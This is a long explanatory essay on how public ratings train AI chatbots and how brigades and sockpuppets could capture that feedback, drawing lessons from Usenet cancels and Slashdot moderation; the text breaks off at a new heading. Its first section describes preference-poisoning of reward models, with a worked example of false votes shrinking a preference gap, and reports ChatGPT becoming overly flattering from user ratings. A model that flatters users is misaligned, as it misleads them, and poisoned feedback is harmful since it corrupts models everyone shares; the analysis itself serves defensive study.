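# Lessons from online community governance for models that learn from public feedback

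## How public feedback trains a model, and how it can be captured

The discussion network Usenet, the news sites Slashdot, Digg and Reddit, Wikipedia, and Community Notes, which attaches user-written corrections to posts on X, have all let almost anyone contribute. That openness made them useful, but it also meant that each had to find a way to stop trolls and organised groups from taking over the result. Companies that build AI chatbots now have a similar problem, because they train their models partly on public ratings and reactions.

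A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict a very large body of text, then adjust them so that the answers suit people better. Some of their evidence about what suits people comes from users, who may give an answer a thumbs up, choose between two answers, or keep a piece of suggested code. Users of a product normally share the same weights, so one person's rating can very slightly shift the answers that everyone else gets. Many people acting together might shift them a lot through their ratings.

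### From a reaction to a changed model

Meta's paper *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is one of the fuller published accounts of how public feedback trains a model. It covers 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Since the public launch, each round has started with logs of real conversations from the product. Software removes whatever fails privacy and safety checks, thins out very similar prompts, and limits any one character to 3% of the sample, however popular it is. Trained annotators read what remains and, among other tasks, pick the more engaging of two candidate answers. Their picks train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how people would rate an answer.

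Next, the chat model writes fresh answers and the reward model scores them. Some high-scoring answers become examples for the chat model to imitate. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the training software changes the weights a little at a time to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from an earlier version. Meta then gives the new model to a random group of users, typically 10% of traffic for a week, and compares their engagement with that of a group using the old model. After the release, the logging starts again.

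The public's own reactions have surprisingly little influence in this process. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict hearts, thumbs and written complaints, but found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only two predictions, whether the user would keep chatting and whether the user would give a thumbs up, and only to help choose training examples. The main reward came from the annotators, so trying to manipulate this model through thumbs ratings would have had little effect.

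*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, describes a method that gives users a more direct say. The researchers used heart reactions to the Meta AI chatbot's answers to train a reward model that predicted which answers would get a heart. They used its score alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They used the reactions without major filtering and kept adversarial examples in the data, relying on the safety score to offset the harm. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline.

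Users leave a heart on only about 0.1% of messages, though. A million answers would therefore bring in roughly a thousand hearts, and a group that added another thousand would supply half of the positive examples. Open systems have long had low participation. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) cites a rule of thumb for social media that about 90% of users only look, 9% edit or vote, and 1% post anything new, so about 10% of users decide what the rest see.

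Hearts and thumbs let users rate a single answer. A pairwise choice records which of two answers to the same prompt someone preferred, so the rater doesn't need an absolute standard of quality. Developers can also use people's behavior as feedback, without asking for ratings. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with a simplified example in which the model gets 0.75 points when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects one, and gets nothing when it makes no suggestion. With those numbers, the model gains on average from making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. For Composer, its larger coding model, Cursor also checks whether an edit stays in the user's code.

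Behaviour is plentiful and probably harder to fake than a click, since faking a "kept edit" requires at least pretending to program. But it isn't always easy to learn from. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied the complaints and corrections people type during ordinary chats. Training on the content of those remarks helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

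Developers also differ in how often they repeat the loop. Periodic retraining means gathering feedback over weeks or months, then training, testing and releasing a new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. Online learning means updating a deployed model repeatedly from what its current users do. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) of Tab and collect the data for the next step. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the cycle takes about five hours for Composer, including a run of automatic tests before each release. These cycles are kept short because the training method works best on reactions to the current model, and every update turns the existing data into reactions to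 an older one.

Nie and colleagues use "online reinforcement learning" to mean that the model produces new answers during training and a reward model scores them. This stage uses no live votes, though the word "online" may suggest that it does.

### Turning votes into a score

Most reward models that learn from pairwise choices rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and ties the scores to the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another:

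P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(rA − rB), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability is one half, and it approaches one as A's score rises further above B's. Training starts from the votes and looks for the scores that make those votes most likely.

Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 80 prefer A. The best-fitting gap is the one for which the sigmoid equals 0.8, which is ln(80/20) = 1.39. If somebody then adds 40 false votes for B, the count becomes 80 to 60 and the gap falls to ln(80/60) = 0.29. A still leads, but 61 false votes would have put B ahead.

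False votes can affect training even when they don't change which answer wins. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard result for where reinforcement learning would end up if it worked perfectly: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). Training therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). The setting β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and a smaller β allows a larger move. With β at 1, the honest votes multiply the odds by 4, and the contaminated votes by 1.33. With β at 0.1, the honest votes multiply them by about a million and the contaminated votes by about 18, so the forty false votes leave A the favourite but remove nearly all of its lead.

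A real reward model is a large network that scores answers to a huge number of prompts, so it doesn't fit any single pair as neatly as this. Votes on one pair also affect the scores of answers in similar pairs. This can help when honest votes on related questions dilute the false ones, but it can also hurt when false votes change the scores of answers that no attacker rated.

Two other methods don't use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the chat model's weights directly so that the chosen answer in each pair becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which uses single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs, and makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely.

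KTO therefore suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which is abundant and easy to collect. When raters contradict each other, its default settings favour the majority, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the people in such datasets may not represent the wider population. This matters for capture because the majority KTO favours is only a majority of the people who chose to rate.

### Trolls, brigades, sockpuppets and capture

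Here, a troll is a contributor who deliberately gives bad content or false ratings. Researchers often use the word more broadly. *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (2017), for instance, counts swearing and personal attacks as trolling, and argues that committed trolls are too few to account for all the trolling online. When ratings train a model, a rater's politeness matters less than their honesty, so someone who swears but rates answers truthfully is not a troll in this sense.

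A brigade is a group that coordinates its votes, ratings or edits to change an outcome. The definition of *Brigading* from IFTAS, an organisation that supports moderators on decentralised social networks, also includes mass false reporting meant to get an account suspended, which uses a community's defences against its members.

A sockpuppet is an extra account that one person runs while posing as someone else, and using many such accounts is a Sybil attack. *An Army of Me* (2017) uses the term for any account whose owner controls at least one other, even without deception. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) adds the requirement that the accounts operate at the same time at some point, which excludes a banned user who comes back under a new name. In the voting example, the 40 false votes have the same effect on the score whether they come from 40 people or from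 one person with 40 accounts. The defence differs, however, because identity checks can catch sockpuppets but not a brigade of real people.

Capture occurs when a minority gains lasting control over what an open system shows, keeps or learns. The idea comes from political economy, where "state capture" means that a firm or interest group takes over the machinery of government for its own ends. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) applies it to the Croatian Wikipedia, which a small group of administrators controlled from at least 2011 to 2020. Control has to last to count as capture, so defacing a page that somebody repairs within the hour does not qualify.

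Many people give bad ratings without malice, because they press the wrong button or rate without reading. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared the damage done by careless users and trolls, using a small program that learns from users' labels to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. With only honest users, the program misclassified 4% of test messages. The error rate rose to 31% when half the data came from trolls who reversed most of their labels, and to 16% when that half came from careless users who labelled at random much of the time. Careless users did less damage partly because a random label is often right by luck. Random errors also point in different directions and partly cancel out, while deliberate ones don't.

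Honest disagreement seems to do even less harm. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers, then trained one reward model only on the pairs where all three agreed and another on a single randomly chosen opinion per pair. On a test set of unanimous pairs, both models picked the preferred answer about 71% of the time. They studied engagement, which is a matter of taste, and caution that factual work may need stricter agreement.

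These cases are hard to tell apart afterwards. If a plainly threatening message is labelled safe, a second reader can catch the error, but a preference between two decent answers has no correct value to check against. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that even manual screening can't reliably pick out false votes, because they may look like the sincere votes of someone with unusual tastes. They list several ways for such votes to get in, including fake accounts, malware on a user's device and bribes to paid annotators. Bribery matters for a company like Meta, which relies on annotators for most of its signal.

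Public feedback can also produce a bad result without an attacker. OpenAI found this in April 2025, when thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users probably helped make ChatGPT overly flattering.

### Four questions and one difference

Open systems vary enormously in their details, but four questions bring out most of what matters for capture:

1. Who may contribute? The price of a new account is also the price of a sockpuppet.
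2. Who judges the contributions? It could be everybody, a few users at a time, long-serving administrators or paid staff.
3. How does the system combine the judgments? A plain count rewards whoever brings the most votes, while other rules give more weight to a good record or to agreement between opponents.
4. What can people undo, how quickly, and how much good work goes with it?

For Meta's character model, the answers to the first three questions are fairly cautious. Anyone with access can supply conversations, but trained annotators do most of the judging. After a good deal of filtering, Meta combines their choices using the Bradley-Terry formula. Cursor bases far more of its judgments on how its users behave.

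Models differ most from forums on the fourth question. A forum post stays separate and visible, so other people can read it, argue with it or vote it down, and a moderator can delete it without changing the rest of the page. Training mixes feedback into the weights with everything else the model learns, so no particular set of weights holds one account's votes. A developer who discovers a brigade after training can restore an earlier checkpoint, which loses every useful change made since, or train again without the bad ratings. Outsiders can't do much to help detect a brigade because they don't see the ratings.

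How much this difference matters in practice depends a lot on timing, because feedback isn't blended into the model until training begins. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) represents the stored data as a list of prompts, answers and votes. An ordinary user picks the prompt and the vote but never writes the answer, though in the paper's experiments this was still enough to plant false facts in a small model. Each entry is as separate as a forum post, and a company that records which account left it can delete it just as cleanly if somebody notices in time. With months between updates, somebody has a fair chance of doing so. At Composer's fastest pace, however, a brigade that went unnoticed for a week could have contributed feedback to more than thirty successive checkpoints.

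## Usenet: cancelling abuse in a network without an owner

Usenet, which is older than the web, was a worldwide set of discussion groups called newsgroups. Thousands of universities, companies and internet providers each ran a server with its own copy of the posts. A forum moderator can delete a post because somebody controls the machine that stores it, but removing a post from all of Usenet required getting every server to delete its copy.

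### How posts spread

A new post went first to the author's local server, which sent copies to a few neighbouring servers. Those servers sent copies to their own neighbours, and so on until every server that carried the newsgroup had one. To avoid sending posts round in circles, each server added its name to a line at the top of the post, called the Path, and didn't forward the post to any server already listed there (Horton and Adams, 1987, *Standard for Interchange of USENET Messages*).

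A server's operator could close a user's account or refuse everything from another server, but these decisions covered only the operator's own machine. A user who lost an account could get another elsewhere or use an "open" server that let strangers post. Skirvin (1999) explains in *Cancel Messages*, a guide for ordinary users, that each site chose which other sites to accept posts from, how long to keep posts, and which deletion requests to obey.

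Names weren't reliable either, since authors could type whatever they liked in the "From" line. Under the 1987 standard, the author's server was supposed to verify the real account and record it in a separate "Sender" line, but this helped only if the server's administrator was honest and competent.

### Killfiles and the invasion of rec.pets.cats

The simplest defence was the killfile, a personal list of names or phrases to block. The user's newsreader (the program for reading Usenet) hid any post that matched. *Killfile FAQ* (Phillips, 1995) distinguishes local killfiles, which covered one newsgroup, from global ones, which covered them all. Users could set up a killfile without anyone's permission, and nobody else noticed its effects.

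In August 1993 an organised invasion tested killfiles. Members of alt.tasteless, a newsgroup for deliberately disgusting material, began posting in rec.pets.cats, where people talked about their cats. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) retells the story, largely from a 1994 article in Wired. One of the invaders posted a made-up request for help with a cat that was scaring off the owner's dates. The regulars answered with sincere advice, then other members of alt.tasteless added their own suggestions. Hundreds of messages followed over the next few months, including requests for cat recipes. When a real cat owner asked how to keep a neighbour's dog away, the leading invader, a student who called himself Trashcan Man, recommended spraying acid in its face. The regulars worried that somebody might believe him.

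One regular, Karen Kolling, taught the others to write killfiles. This worked until the invaders began posting under forged names. Even before that, killfiles didn't help newcomers who didn't have one and might take the advice about acid seriously.

Killfiles could also block innocent people whose names had been forged. In 1996, during a long series of newsgroup raids known as the Meow Wars, pranksters posted under the name of a real user, Matt Bruce. Vice's *Twenty Years Ago Trolling Was Repeatedly Posting Meow in Usenet Groups* reports that fake Matt Bruces multiplied throughout the year. Anyone who blocked the name would also have stopped seeing the real Bruce's posts.

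The cat owners eventually got relief when Kolling and some friends complained to the invaders' internet providers, rather than through a Usenet tool. Trashcan Man had already lost a free account at Columbia University for crashing its system, and was paying a New York provider called Panix. Panix's owner sent him a stern warning, and he stopped. "I value my Net access," he explained in an interview quoted by Techdirt.

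The threat worked because his account would have been a nuisance to replace. A few years later, accounts were easier to replace. *The Making of an Underclass*, a chapter of a 1990s book about the internet, blames the provider America Online for creating a culture of throwaway accounts by handing out so many free trial disks. People who could get another account from a disk on the front of a magazine had little reason to fear losing the one they had.

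### Moderators and the "Approved" line

Some newsgroups had a moderator, who read every submission before it appeared. Servers emailed new posts to the moderator, who released the good ones with an extra line at the top that began "Approved". This would have stopped the advice about acid, but it delayed posts and gave the moderator a great deal to read.

Servers checked only whether a post had the "Approved" line. Moderators normally put their email address in it, but anyone could type the same address and skip the review. Some groups later added cryptographic signatures, which outsiders couldn't forge.

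According to Skirvin, moderation also gave one person absolute authority over a newsgroup, and that moderator was "pretty much impossible" to remove. Users who disliked the moderator's decisions could complain or start a competing newsgroup. Starting one took little effort in some parts of Usenet, so this was a real check on moderators, but it didn't do much for people who wanted to stay where the readers already were.

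### Cancels, and when to send them

Usenet's designers included a way to delete a post everywhere. An author could send a cancel message, which contained the post's unique identifier and spread from server to server as the post had. Each server that accepted cancels then deleted its copy. But the servers had no good way to check who had sent a cancel, so in practice anyone could delete anyone's post.

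Volunteers used this to fight spam, with programs called cancelbots that searched for unwanted posts and sent a cancel for each. The best-known operator was Chris Lewis. Skirvin reproduces a cancel that Lewis sent in June 1997 for an advertisement posted to a newsgroup for recovering alcoholics. In his note, Lewis counted 503 copies from the same user that day.

The cancellers needed a rule for what counted as spam, and they settled on a formula by Seth Breidbart. A Usenet author could send a separate copy of a message to each newsgroup, or "cross-post" a single copy to several groups at once. The Breidbart index covers both:

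BI = √n₁ + √n₂ + … + √nₖ

Here k is the number of copies, and each n is the number of newsgroups that one copy went to. *Current Spam thresholds and guidelines* (Skirvin and Lewis, 1998) gives the usual limit as an index of 20 within 45 days, after which volunteers could cancel the copies. Ten copies, each posted to nine groups, score 10 × √9 = 30, so they are spam. One copy posted to nine groups scores 3, which is below the limit.

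Because of the square root, cross-posting scores lower than posting separate copies. An author who wanted to reach ninety groups would score 90 with ninety separate copies, 30 with ten copies to nine groups each, and about 9.5 with a single copy to all ninety. Skirvin and Lewis considered cross-posting good behaviour in itself, because it reached more groups with less load on the network. A single post could never break the rule, because it would have had to go to 400 groups and the software didn't allow that.

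Once a spammer had crossed the limit, others could cancel further copies for as long as the total over the previous 45 days stayed above it. The spammer could avoid this by making an obvious effort to stop, including a public promise.

### Why operators accepted a count

The index ignored whether a message was offensive, off-topic or in a good cause, which was most of its appeal. Operators who disagreed about politics, pornography and advertising could still agree that nobody should post the same thing hundreds of times. Skirvin compares spam to somebody shouting through a megaphone in the middle of the night, and argues that stopping the noise isn't censorship because the objection is to the volume. He also reports a belief that cancels based on content would be illegal in the United States, though no court had tested it.

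Operators could also opt out of spam cancels. Spam cancellers put the name of an imaginary server, "cyberspam", in the Path of every cancel. An operator could arrange for the neighbouring server to treat "cyberspam" as another name for the operator's own machine. The neighbour's software then held the cancels back, as if that machine had already received them. Cancellers also had to give a working email address so that people could complain.

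Proposals that relied on somebody's judgment did much worse. David Stodolsky set up a mailing list, Judges-L, to take charge of cancels, and other users rejected it after a short argument. Cancels for copyright violations had some support for a while, but Skirvin says the consensus collapsed, partly because operators wanted to stay out of legal disputes. When an anonymous user decided to cancel everything in the sex newsgroups as "indecent filth", his provider closed the account within hours.

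The counting was not entirely neutral. Skirvin and Lewis counted two posts as copies if they were "substantively identical", which included different texts advertising the same service, so someone still had to read the posts and decide. The volunteers had also written the rule largely to describe their own practice. Lewis, the most prominent canceller, wrote the original guidelines. Their statement that most cancellers followed the rule is probably right, but they had the most reason to say so.

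The rule also did nothing about a group like the cat invaders, because the index limited how often one message could appear and each invader wrote something new. They sent each post to one or two newsgroups, so none would have scored above 1.5. Skirvin and Lewis give cross-posting a cat recipe to the two newsgroups as an example of an attack, but set it aside as beyond the scope of their guidelines.

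The volunteers also made mistakes. Somebody misconfigured a cancelbot so that it cancelled every post from Netcom, a large provider. For a time, the bot that cancelled the most spam belonged to someone known only as Uncle Roadkill, who never answered complaints. Skirvin had no solution and said only that "at least people are outraged".

### Forged cancels

In September 1996 several unknown people sent tens of thousands of cancels for ordinary posts. They copied the volunteers' labelling system, using made-up names such as "geekcancel" for the computing newsgroups and an antisemitic slur for a group about Israeli culture. Servers that accepted cancels deleted the posts, because their software couldn't check whether a post had broken the spam rule. The attack ended after a few days, and Lewis reposted nearly everything, according to Skirvin.

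Killfiles were useless here, because a reader's own filter can't bring back a post that the server has deleted. Moderation didn't help either. A programmer called HipCrime soon released NewsAgent, a free program for sending forged cancels, and moderated newsgroups were among his first targets. His slogan was "if one may cancel, all may cancel", and he said he wanted to make cancelling so unreliable that operators would switch it off.

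Other defences worked better. In many attacks the cancels shared some feature, such as a repeated phrase, so operators could filter them out. A bot called Dave the Resurrector automatically reposted cancelled posts in the newsgroups where administrators held their discussions. In alt.religion.scientology, somebody kept cancelling posts that quoted the Church of Scientology's secret texts, and a program named Lazarus publicly announced each cancel. Skirvin attributes these cancels to the Church. They backfired, because they drew the rest of Usenet's attention to the Church and made the newsgroup very widely read.

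Users of that newsgroup also tried to trace the canceller. Westword's *Hunting Rabbits, Serving Spam* describes how they traced the messages to accounts and had those accounts suspended, but the canceller moved to new ones each time. Forged names had let people evade killfiles in the same way, though replacing a suspended account at least took the attacker some effort.

None of these attackers gained lasting control of what Usenet showed, so this wasn't capture. But HipCrime's slogan was fairly successful in the long run. By 1999, America Online and the search service Dejanews were already ignoring all cancels. In *Cancels and NoCems*, a mailing-list discussion from 2001, a server operator who had altered the software to ignore cancels asked whether everyone else was doing the same. According to a later draft standard, which Julien Élie quoted in the thread *Use of message disposition notification*,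 many sites were ignoring cancels because they were hard to authenticate and had been so widely abused. Operators who ignored cancels were safe from forged ones but also lost the volunteers' spam removal.

### Signed advice and signed requests

With NoCeM (pronounced "no see 'em"), an early spam canceller known as CancelMoose tried to keep the volunteers' work without letting anyone delete posts by forgery. A volunteer published a list of posts they thought weren't worth reading and signed it with PGP, an encryption program, so anyone could check that the list came from that volunteer. Each reader or server operator then chose which volunteers to trust and what to do with their lists. They could delete the posts, mark them as read, or even use the list as a guide to what to read first.

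The system therefore didn't need all of Usenet to agree on one rule. Two volunteers with opposite standards could both publish lists, and a bad list would lose only the people who had chosen to follow it. A signature doesn't guarantee good judgment, but it lets a volunteer build a reputation that nobody else can claim.

Few individual readers made that choice. The Big-8 Management Board's *NoCeM* explains that most newsreaders never supported the system, so server operators used it to filter spam for everybody on their machines. Attackers also forged cancels to delete the lists from the newsgroup that carried them. NoCeM relied on Usenet to deliver its messages, and it worked best on servers that had already stopped obeying ordinary cancels.

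A separate fix dealt with authors who wanted to delete their own posts. Baeuerle (2018), in *Cancel-Locks in Netnews Articles*, sets out a standard that works roughly like this:

1. The author's software creates a secret key for the post and runs it through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse.
2. The post carries the result, called the lock, where everyone can see it.
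3. To cancel the post, the author sends the key.
4. Each server hashes the key and deletes the post only if the result matches the lock.

A moderator or the server where the post first appeared can also add a lock, which lets them remove the post later. Strangers can't remove it, which stops forged cancels but also shuts out the volunteers who cancel spam. Those volunteers still need something like NoCeM, because proving a request is genuine doesn't settle whether a third party should have a say. The standard came out just over 30 years after Horton and Adams published theirs.

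### Punishing a whole provider

When a provider let its customers spam for weeks and ignored complaints, operators could impose the Usenet Death Penalty. In its passive form, they set their own servers to drop every post from that provider. In the active form, volunteers sent cancels for everything the provider's customers posted. Active penalties were far more controversial because the cancels reached every server that accepted them, including those whose operators had never agreed to the penalty. Skirvin describes a procedure of warnings, a public discussion and, if people reached a consensus, a final week for the provider to fix the problem.

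The best-known case involved UUNET, one of the largest internet providers. CNN's *Spamming Leads to UUNET 'Death Penalty'* (1997) reports that a loose coalition of administrators began cancelling its traffic on Friday, 1 August 1997. The following Tuesday, UUNET (1997) announced new measures to make spamming harder and to trace where individual spam messages came from. The timing suggests that the penalty worked. However, doc.surf's *Usenet Death Penalty*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, reports that UUNET's executives called it "digital terrorism" and said they had already been planning to act. By the same account, the organisers ended the penalty on 6 August, and its opponents then cancelled the announcement that it had ended.

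The method was crude, because most of the people who lost their posts had done nothing wrong. It also didn't reach every server. When administrators threatened the cable internet company @Home in January 2000, Internet News' *Usenet Death Penalty Called for @Home* predicted that tens of thousands of servers would process the cancels but that EarthLink and America Online would go on showing @Home's posts. Skirvin thought the penalty was more effective politically than technically, and said the threat alone was enough for most providers. Like the warning from Panix, the threat put pressure on someone who could identify the abuser and had something to lose.

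A reader can use a killfile without anyone's cooperation, but it protects only that reader, and only while abusers keep recognisable names. For a cancel to work across the network, independent operators must be able to check who sent it and must accept the rule behind it. Usenet's volunteers found a rule that operators would accept for repeated messages, but never one for a crowd of people who each wrote something different.

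## Slashdot: rationed moderators who are themselves rated

Slashdot had one owner and one database, so deleting a comment didn't require persuading thousands of independent servers. Rob Malda, a computer science student, and his friend Jeff Bates started the site in 1997 to share news about Linux, a free operating system, and other technology. Editors chose the stories, and readers discussed them in comments. Malda could remove any comment, but the site soon received thousands a day, far more than he could read. He needed readers to sort them and a way to stop the wrong readers from taking over.

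### From 25 moderators to almost anyone

The first comment pages had almost no protection. *Slashdot, open news and informated media* (Stevenson, 2016) describes how readers typed in a name each time they posted, so anyone could sign as "Rob Malda". To remove a comment, Malda had to edit a text file by hand. Some people wrote programs that filled discussions with junk, which regulars called crapflooding. Malda introduced user accounts in the summer of 1998, largely to control spam. The accounts also let him record what each person did on the site, and all his later defences used that record.

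In September 1998 he asked 25 regular contributors to rate comments by adding or subtracting points. He also wrote code that added up the points each user's comments had received, though he had no use for the totals yet. In March 1999, when the 25 could no longer keep up, he used the totals to choose 400 more moderators.

These moderators had written some of the best-rated comments on the site, but some of them abused the job straight away. In a Slashdot post on 25 March, Malda, whose username was CmdrTaco, reported removing about 15. *Slashdot Moderation* (CmdrTaco, 1999) later put the number at several dozen. That is between 4% and perhaps 10% of a group he had picked for good writing. A reader commenting on the March post had warned him that good writers often make poor editors.

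Malda could supervise 25 moderators but not 400, and he expected to have many more. He therefore gave each one fewer points to spend. The first moderators had hundreds, and the 400 had dozens. By September 1999, when almost any regular reader could get a turn at moderating, each moderator had five.

### Scores, karma and five points

Every comment had a score from −1 to 5. Comments from logged-in users normally started at 1 and anonymous ones at 0. Readers could set a threshold to hide comments that scored below it. Slashdot kept the low-scoring comments, so anyone who set the threshold to −1 could read everything. An unfair vote therefore did less harm than a forged cancel on Usenet, though it could still hide a comment from everyone who kept the default threshold.

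The votes on a person's comments also determined their karma, or reputation. In *Slash Moderation*, CmdrTaco (1999) explains that karma began as the sum of those votes, and that new users started at 0. Slashdot later added credit for submitting a story that the editors published, and stopped counting "Funny" votes because Malda valued informative comments more. Users with high karma could start their comments at a score of 2, while comments from users with very low karma started at 0 or −1.

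O'Reilly's *Moderation Configuration Variables*, part of a guide to the site's software, lists the default limits of karma as −25 and 50. Malda set an upper limit because some users had built up such enormous totals that a few negative votes made no difference to them. He also replaced the number with words such as "Good" and "Excellent" because people were treating it like a video game score.

Under the 1999 rules, moderators had to be logged in, have karma of at least 0, and not have one of the newest few thousand accounts. The software also favoured people who read the site an average amount, which excluded casual visitors and people who reloaded it obsessively. Every half hour it gave tokens to some eligible users, and anyone who collected enough became a moderator. Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation* compares the job to jury duty, because users never know when their turn will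 come.

Each vote used one of the moderator's five points and moved a comment up or down by one. Somebody asked why moderators couldn't have unlimited votes on five stories instead, which would have let good moderators do far more. Malda replied in the site's FAQ that he would rather leave a hundred comments unrated than have "some jerk with an axe to grind" rate them badly.

Points expired after three days, because Malda thought people would otherwise save them for a story they felt strongly about. Moderators couldn't vote in a discussion where they had posted, and if they posted after voting, they didn't get their points back. A refund would have let someone moderate forever by voting, waiting for the discussion to die down, and then posting a comment there to reclaim the points. Malda admitted that the ban on voting and posting in the same discussion was controversial, but he kept it.

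Moderators had to give a reason for each vote by choosing a label from a menu. "Insightful" and "Informative" raised the score, while "Troll" and "Offtopic" lowered it. Malda hoped this would make people think before voting. It also gave other users a specific claim to check, such as that a comment was off-topic, which is easier to assess than a bare minus one.

These limits made a brigade much less efficient. Suppose a group has 40 eligible accounts, and each has a 5% chance of holding points on a given day. On average, only two of them could vote against a particular comment that day, whereas a site with unlimited voting would let all 40 vote. However, the range of scores was so narrow that two votes could take an ordinary comment from 1 to −1, though two votes from other people could restore it.

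Malda also made eligible accounts harder to get. In 1999 a sockpuppet could qualify without posting anything, as long as its owner logged in, read the site normally and waited a few weeks. By June 2003, according to the FAQ, an account needed positive karma and the wait was a few months.

### Rating the moderators

In September 1999, Malda added metamoderation, in which users rate other users' moderation decisions. Each metamoderator saw a random selection of votes, with the comments and the moderators' reasons, and marked each vote "fair" or "unfair". According to the current FAQ, the oldest 92.5% of accounts can metamoderate, so it is much easier to become a metamoderator than a moderator.

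The verdicts changed the moderator's karma, and a moderator who lost enough karma would not get another turn. According to Stevenson, Malda later had to adjust the software to ignore metamoderators who leaned too far in one direction, for example by calling everything unfair.

Random selection made it hard for a brigade to protect its own members, because it couldn't seek out their votes and approve them. A group that did 1% of all the metamoderating would supply only about 1% of the verdicts on its own votes.

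Moderators stayed anonymous. In an interview on Slashdot in January 2000, Malda said he was thinking about changing this, but worried that people would start discussing the moderation instead of the story. Metamoderation let users hold moderators to account without knowing who they were.

Slashdot still relied on paid editors for some moderation. They had unlimited points and used them mainly against crapfloods, in which a single malicious user could post dozens of comments, because ordinary moderators would have wasted many of their points on these. Metamoderators rated the editors' votes too. According to the FAQ in April 2003, they considered 83.6% of the editors' negative votes fair, compared with 79.1% of everyone else's. For positive votes, the figure was about 95% for both groups.

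### Two months of votes

In *Slash(dot) and Burn*, Lampe and Resnick (2004) analysed Slashdot's logs from 31 May to 30 July 2003, which covered 489,948 comments, 293,608 moderations and 1,576,937 metamoderations. At the time, about a third of a million people visited the site each day, and a typical story received 257 comments.

Rationing spread moderation power across many people. In two months, 24,069 people moderated, and half of them cast seven votes or fewer. The busiest moderator outside the staff cast 164, less than 0.06% of the total. Nearly 8,000 of the moderators posted no comments during the period. Malda seems to have been right that enough silent readers were willing to moderate, which was his defense of the ban on posting and voting in the same discussion.

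Metamoderators agreed with 92% of the votes they reviewed, including 94% of positive votes but only 77% of negative ones, so users found it much easier to agree on which comments were good than on which to hide. In his guidelines, Malda asked moderators to concentrate on promoting good comments, and 79% of all votes were positive.

Only 453 moderators, about 2%, got more disagreement than agreement from metamoderators. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that metamoderation worked. Metamoderation had been running for almost four years by 2003 and may have driven out the worst moderators, but it's also possible that there were never many. Lampe and Resnick had no comparable logs from before metamoderation to check this against.

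A careful cheat could also have stayed out of the 2%. Most honest moderators got an "unfair" verdict now and then, and only 14% of all moderators never got one. A moderator who voted fairly nine times out of ten and used the tenth vote to help a cause would have had an ordinary record.

### Late votes and uncorrected mistakes

Only 28% of comments received any vote from moderators, and almost half of those received just one. Moderators had no reason to vote on a comment they thought already had the right score, so the low share wasn't necessarily a failure. But no one can tell from the logs whether ten moderators read a comment with no votes and accepted its score, or none ever saw it.

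The votes also tended to come late. In a typical discussion, half of the comments had appeared within 174 minutes. More than 40% of the comments that reached a score of 4 took longer than that to get there, so many readers had probably left before the scores could help them. Moderators marked down bad comments faster. Half of the comments that fell to 0 or below did so within 28 minutes, partly because an ordinary comment needed only one negative vote to reach 0 but three positive votes to reach 4.

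Unfair votes often went uncorrected because metamoderation punished the moderator but didn't change the comment's score. Another moderator had to happen to see the comment and use a point to correct it. When at least two-thirds of metamoderators considered a vote unfair, another moderator reversed it only 34% of the time if it was positive and 40% if it was negative. Users made more than five metamoderations for every moderation, yet most of the votes they identified as unfair still affected comments' scores.

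Moderators were less likely to vote on comments that arrived late or started with a low score. They voted on 59% of the comments in the first fifth of a discussion but only 7% in the last fifth, and on 30% of comments that started at 2 but only 9% of those that started at −1. The neglected comments may have been worse. Lampe and Resnick tried to rule this out by allowing for the author's karma, anonymity and the length of the comment. The differences remained, but none of these factors measures quality directly.

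The unfair negative votes were better evidence that low-scoring comments got less attention. Another moderator reversed the vote 57% of the time when the comment stood at 4, but only 25% of the time when it stood at −1. Metamoderators had rejected all of these votes, so lack of attention is a more likely explanation than the comments' quality. Moderators, like other readers, could hide low-scoring comments, and those who did never saw the ones whose scores most needed correcting.

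The evidence from waiting times is less convincing. Lampe and Resnick write that comments with low starting scores waited longer for their first vote, but their figures show the opposite, with a median wait of 37 minutes for comments that started at −1 and 108 minutes for those that started at 2. They also couldn't tell how much moderators were following earlier votes.

As a remedy, they proposed a view for moderators that would include comments too few moderators had seen, whatever their score. Once enough moderators had passed over a comment without voting, the software could assume that its score was right. This would take moderators slightly more effort. Giving extra weight to the first few votes would also speed up moderation, but it would give more power to the first moderators to arrive, which Malda had been trying to avoid.

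### When the community is wrong

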